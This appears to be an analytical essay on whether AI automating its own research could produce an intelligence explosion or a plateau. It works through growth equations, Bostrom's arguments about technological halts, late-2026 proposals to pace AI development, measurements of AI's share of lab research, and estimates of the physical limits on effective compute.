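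In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), reports that an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

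The L in Jones's equation need not consist of people. A company can run more copies of a model whenever it has more computers, without waiting twenty years or more for a child to grow up and finish a doctorate. The results in mathematics are strong evidence that research need not shrink with the population.

AI wouldn't have to do much to remove the ceiling. If the number of human researchers fell by 1% a year, AI would only have to raise research per remaining researcher by about 1% a year, indefinitely. Total research would then stay constant, and technology would keep rising, though more and more slowly. For technology to keep growing by 1% a year with β = 3, total research would have to grow by 3% a year, so research per remaining researcher would have to grow by about 4% a year.

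People are still involved, even in mathematics. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents proved one case of this number theory conjecture with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Mathematics is also unusually suited to AI, because it needs no laboratories and a computer can check the answers. A new drug still has to go through trials on patients, which take years however quickly someone thinks of it.

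These results undermine the assumption behind the Empty Planet, that fewer people must mean less research. If AI systems do the research, the same equation can even produce an explosion. But the results don't show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find, because a new method may solve many problems quickly and then run into the ones it can't handle.

### Impossible, too difficult or unwanted

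Bostrom asks what could make technology level off permanently above its present level but below the point where it would fundamentally change the human condition. He considers three possible causes and finds none convincing.

Bostrom doubts that the laws of physics make further advance impossible, because they appear to allow societies very different from ours, such as ones in which people live for many centuries. He also sees nothing fundamental that would prevent people from developing the technology for such societies. The physical limits on energy and computing support his view, since they lie many orders of magnitude above present use.

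Further advance might instead be possible but too difficult. Bostrom answers that if the difficulty is just a long series of manageable steps, it will only delay progress. A permanent barrier might exist if the necessary technologies were enormously complex systems in which any error was fatal, and which nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts.

Some writers think such barriers exist. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety mechanisms often make complex systems more dangerous, because they add new ways for things to go wrong. Hiring more guards, for example, gives an attacker more people to recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar argument about large software projects. Bostrom finds these arguments doubtful. He adds that barriers would have to block all three of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, since any one of them might be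 enough to change the human condition.

In his answer about long series of steps, Bostrom assumes that people keep working on them. In the Empty Planet scenario, every step might be feasible and people might have unlimited time, but all the research they ever did would add up to only a century's worth at today's level. This doesn't contradict Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which applies only if research never effectively ceases, but it does mean that research could fade away without any of his three causes.

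The third cause is a decision to stop. Bostrom uses "decide" loosely, to include institutions or attitudes that block research without anyone intending it. Kenny's point about growing aversion to risk could be an example. Bostrom thinks a halt of this kind faces four problems:

1. Enough people would have to turn against technological progress.
2. The halt would have to cover every country and every underground group.
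3. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years or more.
4. Whatever enforced it, such as mind control or total surveillance, must not itself transform the human condition.

The fourth problem is partly about definitions and is less serious than the other three. A world whose government watched everyone and controlled their motives might count as posthuman in Bostrom's scheme. But if that government had stopped research, technology would still have levelled off below its maximum.

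### Deliberate halts in practice

Two proposals and one company's decision from late 2026 show how far AI companies and politicians are from a halt like this. All three are about AI rather than technology in general.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay involves one company and has a planned end, so it is closer to a safety check than to a halt.

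OpenAI's proposal would involve more companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a plan by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would change over time, and a company could pass one once it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Progress would therefore stop for good only if nobody ever showed this. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

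The agreement would also need a reliable way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. If he is right, a company could stay under the measured limit while its systems kept improving.

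The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, comes closest to a real halt. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. If it did, it would directly bind only the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.

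These moves suggest that Bostrom's first problem is easier to solve than he thought, at least for AI. People who lead AI companies now publicly support limits on AI. Supporting limits still falls far short of opposing technological progress, and many supporters want to make AI safe so that they can keep using it.

A ban on AI alone would leave biotechnology and every other field free to advance. Bostrom would regard this as a fatal flaw, but Jones's model makes it look less serious. If the number of human researchers were shrinking and AI were the only way to replace them, a lasting ban on AI researchers could be enough to bring technology as a whole to a plateau below the maximum, without a ban on research itself. But the population would have to keep falling, and the ban would have to cover both superintelligence and AI systems that help with research.

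A global halt would need the agreement of every country able to do the research, and a way to catch cheats. If only one country stopped, the others could continue. Japan restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, and by the time American warships arrived in 1853, other countries' technology had moved far ahead of its own.

Large AI projects are fairly easy to find because they need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They would become harder to find if software kept improving. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a project that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 100 in ten years' time. A halt that limited computing power but allowed research on software would therefore become harder to enforce every year.

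Making a halt permanent is harder still. If a halt has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts 10,000 years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000. If 20 countries each had an independent 1% chance of restarting research in a given year, the halt would have an 18% chance of failing each year.

But the risk could fall over time as people lost the necessary skills or the authorities got better at enforcement. If it fell fast enough, a halt could last forever. Bostrom accepts that a very stable political system with much greater powers of surveillance might keep things as they are for a very long time. Such a government would have to prevent everyone else from doing advanced research while keeping enough experts to recognise that research.

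## What an intelligence explosion requires

In Jones's equation, technology plateaus if the number of researchers shrinks. An intelligence explosion can occur if AI systems do the research, because better technology then supplies more researchers as well as more ideas. The outcome depends largely on λ, which measures how much adding researchers helps, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

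### The threshold

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do. Let C be the computing power that runs them, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research they do with each unit of computing power. Doubling either one is like hiring twice as many researchers, so research labour is

L = C × A

Another name for this product is effective compute. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

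dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The next improvement is also harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With fixed computing power, growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is greater, growth slows but never stops. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, treated AI labour the same way in 1985.

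The table shows how much efficiency would improve in three cases. In each, A starts at 1 and initially grows fast enough to double in a year.

| Year | λ − β = 0.2 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 370 | 32 | 14 |
| 7 | 44 million | 128 | 30 |
| 10 | – | 1,024 | 77 |

The fastest curve reaches infinity after 7.2 years, although after one year it is only about 5% above the exponential.

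Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past data without knowing either number separately. When research effort grows steadily, λ/β is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio is about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the United States economy as a whole, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, and the ratio for AI software could be above or below that.

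The feedback still matters below the threshold. If λ is less than β and computing power grows at rate c, the growth rate of A settles at

g = λc / (β − λ)

If human researchers did the work and their number grew at the same rate, technology would grow at λc/β. Automation therefore speeds up long-run growth by a factor of β/(β − λ). With λ = 1, this factor is only 1.5 when β = 3 but 5 when β = 1.25, so research that narrowly misses the threshold could still progress several times as fast as before.

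Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this model, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence. He thinks of it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter. But he doubts that even unlimited effective compute would be enough for every skill. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and systems might level off on tasks that lack such a check.

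### Several kinds of research at once

Besides improving software, AI systems could design better chips, which could run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of sectors in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive.

Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for software and 0.6 for chips, so neither could produce an intelligence explosion alone. If research labour grows by 10% a year, each technology eventually improves by 6% a year. But AI researchers are software running on chips, so both improvements add to research labour. Together they make it grow by 12% a year, up from 10%, and the extra labour makes both technologies improve faster. In this example, growth accelerates if the two ratios add up to more than 1.

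Reinvestment adds another feedback loop. Suppose the ratios add up to only 0.9, so that 10% growth in research labour produces improvements equivalent to 9% more research labour. Growth would then fade. But better technology also raises economic output, and companies could spend part of the extra output on computers. If those computers added another 2%, research labour would grow by 11% and growth would accelerate.

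Davidson and colleagues show that growth in their network becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

The 5% is the most striking part of that result, because it means most of the economy could still depend on people when growth exploded. The six years deserve less weight. In the one-sector equation, the time to infinity is 1/((λ − β)g₀), where g₀ is the initial growth rate. If λ − β is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the explosion in the table takes 14.4 years instead of 7.2, and if it is zero, the explosion never happens. Nobody has measured λ or β for AI research precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

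Some economists put more weight on automating production than on automating research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) reviews models of an economy in which AI could do essentially all work. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up, but might not be enough to transform growth by itself. This is compatible with the simulation, which also automates some work outside software.

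### Improvement comes in rounds

These equations treat improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds. A company trains a model, and the model helps to build its successor, which can't contribute until its own training is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that whether growth can be singular depends largely on it.

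Singular growth is impossible if every round of improvement takes the same time, however much each round achieves. Under the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, A reaches infinity after six months if it starts at 2. If improvement instead comes once a year and adds A² each time, A goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite in every year.

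For A to reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds must happen before then. Solomonoff described a case where this would happen. Suppose AI systems take over making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months.

| Round | Length of the round | Time left until year 4 | Speed at the end |
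|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 16 times |
| 10 | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about a million times |

Rounds lasting 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years add up to 4 years, because each round takes half of the remaining time. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit into four years, and speed goes to infinity as the four years end.

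Rounds can also keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. Suppose round n takes 2/n years, so the rounds last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. There would be about 80 rounds in the first ten years and about 12,000 in the first twenty. But the sum 2 + 1 + ⅔ + ½ + … grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds would finish before any given date. If round n took 2/n² years instead, infinitely many rounds would fit into about 3.3 years, and there would be a singularity.

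Ord proves that two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for singular growth when improvement comes in rounds:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number.
2. A eventually exceeds every finite level if there are enough rounds.

He calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. Failing either one rules out a singularity, however well the other is met. If round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, A reaches a singularity after about a century.

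In the real world, generation times almost certainly have a minimum. The feedback loops in AI research also vary widely in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades, and developing a better method for the main stage of a model's training can take months. AI systems can rewrite their own scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds. But Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same, because each improves only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

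Growth would still be fast if each round had a minimum length. Suppose each round in Solomonoff's example took at least a month. After four years computers would be 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. After five years they would be more than 250,000 times as fast, with speed still doubling every month. On Ord's account, the normal case is growth that is super-exponential for a while without being singular.

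So the infinity in the six-year result, like the one in Roodman's model, is a sign that the model leaves something out, and the length of a round is a good candidate. But a model that wrongly predicts infinity can still correctly predict the rapid acceleration that an intelligence explosion requires.

Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. This seems sensible, since companies know their training times much more precisely than anyone knows λ or β.

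### How much AI research AI systems do now

The equations assume that AI systems can do all of the research, but so far these systems do only part of it. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examines how coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks by themselves, affect OpenAI's own research. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives the main figures, which cover tasks that researchers gave to agents and the agents finished without help.

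| How long the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better agents might not explain the whole increase, because the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to hand over.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A feedback loop without people would need agents to do all of these things reliably. A project of five tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success and nobody to fix mistakes, would succeed about 2% of the time.

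OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users at $23,000. Each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team in exchange for three months with the best agents. If they meant that the smaller team with agents would get as much done, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

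Good's argument depends on whether AI systems can contribute ideas as well as labour. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about AI agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate important ideas for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

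Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The figure may be unreliable because it is based partly on Claude's own ratings.

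Neither company's figures directly show whether AI is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

This is some of the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has started, but it has serious weaknesses. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is also hard to explain by the work that Claude leads alone. If that 26% of the work had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, research would have been only about 1.35 times as fast. For the estimate to be right,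 AI must also have saved a lot of time on work that people lead, or something else must have contributed.

An intelligence explosion requires AI's speed-up of research to keep increasing as the models improve. Even a reliable estimate of 1.9 would be evidence only of faster progress. If the speed-up stayed at 1.9, progress would follow its old curve at nearly twice the speed. A constant speed-up could also be dangerous, since Ord notes that a tenfold one would fit a decade of human progress into every year.

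Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than every earlier model. Outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. If better software produces most of the gains, a feedback loop could increase capabilities a lot before anyone had to build more computers.

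But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the computers available for experiments have multiplied. The past contribution of algorithms therefore doesn't show how fast they would improve if computing power stayed fixed, the case the λ > β threshold concerns.

Early gains might also be the easy ones. In response to observers who think AI agents are only picking low-hanging fruit, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will fill baskets quickly at first, then leave the rest of the tree to people. The robot's reach matters more than its speed, so a burst of progress like the one METR found is weak evidence about what happens once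 the easy improvements are gone.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is weak. One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find, as they did in chipmaking, and he sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception.

Thorstad's objection doesn't settle the matter, because the equation already includes diminishing returns as β, and growth can accelerate despite them if λ is larger than β. Chips are a good example for the opposing view, because each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. The objection is much stronger against anyone who assumes that a system twice as capable will improve itself twice as fast. It would also be strong if AI software resembled the whole economy, where λ/β is about a third.

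He also argues that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. But the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it, as Ord's point about chess ratings shows. The feedback loop depends on how much faster a better system does AI research, and chess ratings are a poor guide to that.

Bottlenecks are a more difficult objection. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

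1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a fraction p of research is automated, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the automated part runs. Automating 90% of research would make it at most ten times as fast, and automating 99% at most a hundred times as fast.

Ordinary software development already shows something like this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The gap between coding activity and releases would arise if coding took a little over a third of the time on a job, since making coding 2.8 times as fast would then make the whole job only 1.3 times as fast. The remaining work could include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it.

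AI companies might face weaker bottlenecks than other software firms, since they don't need to find customers for algorithms they use themselves, and their results are often easier to measure. But they have their own bottlenecks, such as large training runs, which take time however quickly agents write the code.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Under the formula, research keeps doubling in speed only if the share of work still done at human pace keeps halving, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. This might happen if better AI systems keep taking over the remaining tasks. If one essential task is never automated, the speed-up stops at the limit that task sets.

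Computing power for experiments could be such a limit. If each new idea needs a fixed number of experiments and the company can't buy more computers, adding AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for the machines, and λ would in effect fall to zero. More efficient software might help by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. But some ideas only show their value in large models, and testing those will still take a lot of computing power. So the software feedback loop depends on how well clever choices can replace large experiments, and nobody knows this yet for research done mostly by AI.

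Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related problem with λ. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models assume that this gets no harder as researchers are added, so doubling their number from a thousand has the same proportional effect on progress as doubling it from a billion.

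The estimates of λ may not hold during an intelligence explosion, because they all come from human research communities, which have never grown a millionfold in a few years. If λ started at 1 and fell towards zero as the number of AI researchers rose, growth could accelerate at first and then slow down once λ fell below β. The Epoch AI article still concludes that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion, though later than the usual models predict. AI researchers could avoid part of the problem by thinking faster, which speeds up steps that have to happen one after another.

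### From AI research to the rest of the world

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighs arguments for and against the idea that AI could make the whole economy grow about ten times faster. The main argument in favour is that companies could build AI workers much as they build machines. Doubling both machines and workers would double output, and the extra output would pay for still more of both. Better technology would make each doubling come sooner than the last. Companies might also increase their AI workforce very quickly, and output could jump if they automated many jobs within a short time.

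They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want, and the possibility of slow automation. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive on their own. Regulation and physical bottlenecks were among the hardest to dismiss. For example, a government can refuse permission for a power station however good its design is, and the concrete needed to build one takes time to set. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it wasn't justified.

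Some of that uncertainty has since shrunk. In 2023 it was reasonable to ask whether AI systems could do original research at all, and the results in mathematics have shown that they can. It is still unclear how quickly governments will allow AI to run factories, or how many factories people can build in a year.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will do more to determine the pace than AI's capabilities will. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

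The argument that organisations adopt AI slowly is much stronger for the wider economy than for AI companies. A hospital may need years to change how it treats patients, but AI companies can give their agents new work within days, and their researchers have already changed how they work within a single year. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin inside a few companies while most other organisations were still adapting. It would be harder to sustain if it relied on the rest of the economy to pay for computers and build power stations. The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks also matters inside AI companies, because choosing a research direction is open-ended.

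Forecasts from people who follow this research closely still differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel had predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

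Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. A major reason Patel changed that view was the speed of progress in mathematics, which shows how fast AI can go from helping with research to leading it. But AI research may well make this shift more slowly, because testing an idea can require training a large model, while a mathematician can check a proof without doing so.

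## Where an intelligence explosion would stop

An intelligence explosion requires AI capability to rise very fast for a time, but not forever. If AI capability has a ceiling, an explosion would lead quickly to a plateau, so the two outcomes are compatible. How much that matters in the long run depends on how high the plateau would be and whether anything could later raise it.

### Four phases

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through four phases:

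1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each round of improvement. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability nears a ceiling and levels off, as on a logistic curve.

Growth runs into two limits here. A minimum generation time ends the acceleration, and a ceiling on capability later ends the growth.

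For example, suppose each round doubles capability. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of a month. Without that minimum, capability would go to infinity after ten years. With it, rounds would stop getting shorter after about nine years and 24 doublings. If the ceiling is 13 orders of magnitude above the starting point, or about 43 doublings, capability would reach 90% of the ceiling in just under two more years.

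The ceiling would be hard to detect in advance. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is still seven-eighths of its maximum when capability reaches an eighth of the ceiling. If the maximum is one doubling a month, the rate would fall to half of that less than three months later.

The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added the same amount, capability would rise in a straight line.

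### Six possible ceilings

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion could stop, most of them below the limits of intelligence itself. He notes that people sometimes assume it would stop only at those limits, and so picture the result as omniscient or perfectly rational.

| Ceiling | Why progress stops | Is AI well below the technological maximum? |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | The first AI has flaws that it and its successors can't overcome | Yes |
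| Training data | Some skills depend on knowledge that is missing from the data, such as things people can't put into words | Yes, in those skills |
| The kind of algorithm | Even the best neural network may be far worse than the best possible program | Probably |
| The kind of hardware | Even the best silicon chip may be far from what physics allows | Probably |
| Resources | The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it is slow | Not in design, but a larger system might be smarter |
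| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner can't know or do everything | No |

The first four would produce a plateau below the technological maximum. It would last only until someone found better data, a better algorithm or a better kind of chip, and the AI systems could help with the search. The plateau would be permanent only if both people and very capable AI kept failing to find these improvements or stopped looking. Bostrom conjectures that continued research eventually finds every important capability, which implies that they would succeed if they kept looking.

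AI could also reach the limits of intelligence before technology reached its maximum. Even a perfect reasoner could lose a game in which it started at a big disadvantage, and it couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. It would also have to run experiments to learn about the world, so medicine might keep advancing long after AI had stopped getting smarter.

Two explosions could also stop at different levels. If one company's methods ran out of useful data and another's didn't, the second company's systems could end up far more capable, even if its explosion started later.

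### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, February 2025) estimates how far effective compute could rise, setting aside regulation and other human constraints. Improvements in software, chip technology and the number of chips multiply to give the total increase in effective compute, so their orders of magnitude add.

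They thought better software could contribute about 13 orders of magnitude. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, software could gain 5 orders of magnitude by matching the brain's efficiency. It could probably do better than the brain, too, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and have to coordinate through language, and evolution is a blind search. They estimated these further gains at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

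Better chip technology could contribute about 6 orders of magnitude. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. At room temperature, the minimum energy for erasing a bit allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At about ten erasures per operation, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times today's figure. Chips of the current kind could improve only about 200-fold, so an explosion that relied on them would stop at about 1/15,000 of this limit. Reversible computing might exceed the limit.

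Making more chips could add about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all the Sun's output in space would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

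Davidson and colleagues called this a "rough research note" and said they were less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. A month later, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lowered the software figure to about 12 orders of magnitude, with 7 above the brain, though the paper's summary still gives 13.

The software figure is the least reliable of the three. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimated the distance to the limits in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said their method was mainly to ask people how much software could improve beyond the brain and have others review the guesses. He called the allowance for improvements nobody had identified "especially ungrounded".

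The distance to the limit also depends on the starting point. If a model as capable as a top human expert needed only 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, it would use 100 times as much computation as a person instead of 100,000 times. The limit would be the same, but AI would already have used up three of the 13 orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests that most past progress in software might have come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might have come from a few changes that help more when training uses more computing power. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips might run out of software improvements long before it gained 13 orders of magnitude.

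The figure for chip production on Earth is generous for a different reason. It assumes three thousand times today's energy use, which is over 40% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Solar panels with 20% efficiency on 1% of the planet's surface, about half the area of the United States, would supply only about ten times today's energy use. Chip production could then contribute about 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5, and people might well object to covering even that much land.

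### How long it would take

The table shows how long AI would take to use up the room for progress in the February estimate at different constant speeds. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months.

| Sources of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | One doubling a year | Tenfold a year | One doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
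| Software | 13 | 43 | 43 years | 13 years | 3.6 years |
| Software and chip technology | 19 | 63 | 63 years | 19 years | 5.3 years |
| All three, on Earth | 24 | 80 | 80 years | 24 years | 6.6 years |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 33 | 110 | 110 years | 33 years | 9.1 years |

Even without accelerating, effective compute would reach its limit on Earth in 24 years if it kept growing at its recent pace of tenfold a year.

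Large errors in the estimated ceiling would make little difference to when a fast explosion ends. If the true ceiling were a million times higher than estimated, AI would need about 20 more doublings to reach it. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, but less than two years at one a month.

Davidson and colleagues thought doublings could conceivably come about once a day, roughly 100 times the recent pace. At that rate, AI would use up all 13 orders of magnitude from software in six weeks. They argued that developers could test some improvements to an already trained model within a day. For chip production, they pointed out that two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, so a stock of brains can double almost daily in nature. But a fly's brain can't run whatever software someone wants, and flexible chips might take much longer to make. The comparison shows that fast copying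 is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how soon a chip factory could do it.

Speed has the same effect in Hanson's calculation for the whole economy. His 667 doublings take 10,000 years at one every 15 years, but only about 27 years at one every 15 days. Growth at the faster rate would have to stop much sooner, because energy use that doubled every 15 days would equal the Sun's entire output in less than two years. Nobody could have reached another star by then, since the nearest is over four light years away.

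### Stopping and starting again

A constant growth rate is a simplification, because the three sources of improvement work at different speeds. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a leading model took about three months. Making as many new AI chips as already existed would take about a year, and building new chip factories takes several years. Software research will probably also be the easiest to automate, since it needs no physical work and AI companies already have the data.

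They therefore thought that an explosion might come in stages. In one of their scenarios, software improves very quickly but slows after about 3 orders of magnitude. AI then progresses slowly until better chips and new factories start another acceleration. In another, software and chip technology never accelerate enough by themselves, and the explosion builds up gradually as robots produce more chips. In the fastest scenario, software gains at least 6 orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI speeds up chipmaking so much that there is no noticeable pause.

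Leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These figures are rough judgements, but the order makes sense because robots that can build more robots and chip factories don't depend on a steady supply of new ideas.

A pause between stages could easily be mistaken for a plateau. If AI stopped improving for two years, people might conclude that it had reached its ceiling when further progress only required more factories to be built. The growth curve could look the same in both cases, so people would need to know what caused the slowdown to tell them apart.

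### Measures that go to infinity

The opposite mistake is also possible, because some measures of AI can go to infinity while ability levels off. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is the average time a system works before it fails. Suppose a system fails 10% of its one-hour tasks, and this failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
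|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

Reliability rises in a straight line over ten months and stops at 100%. Over the same period, the time between failures, A, grows hyperbolically according to dA/dt = kA² and reaches infinity. This is possible because a system that never fails has no time between failures to measure.

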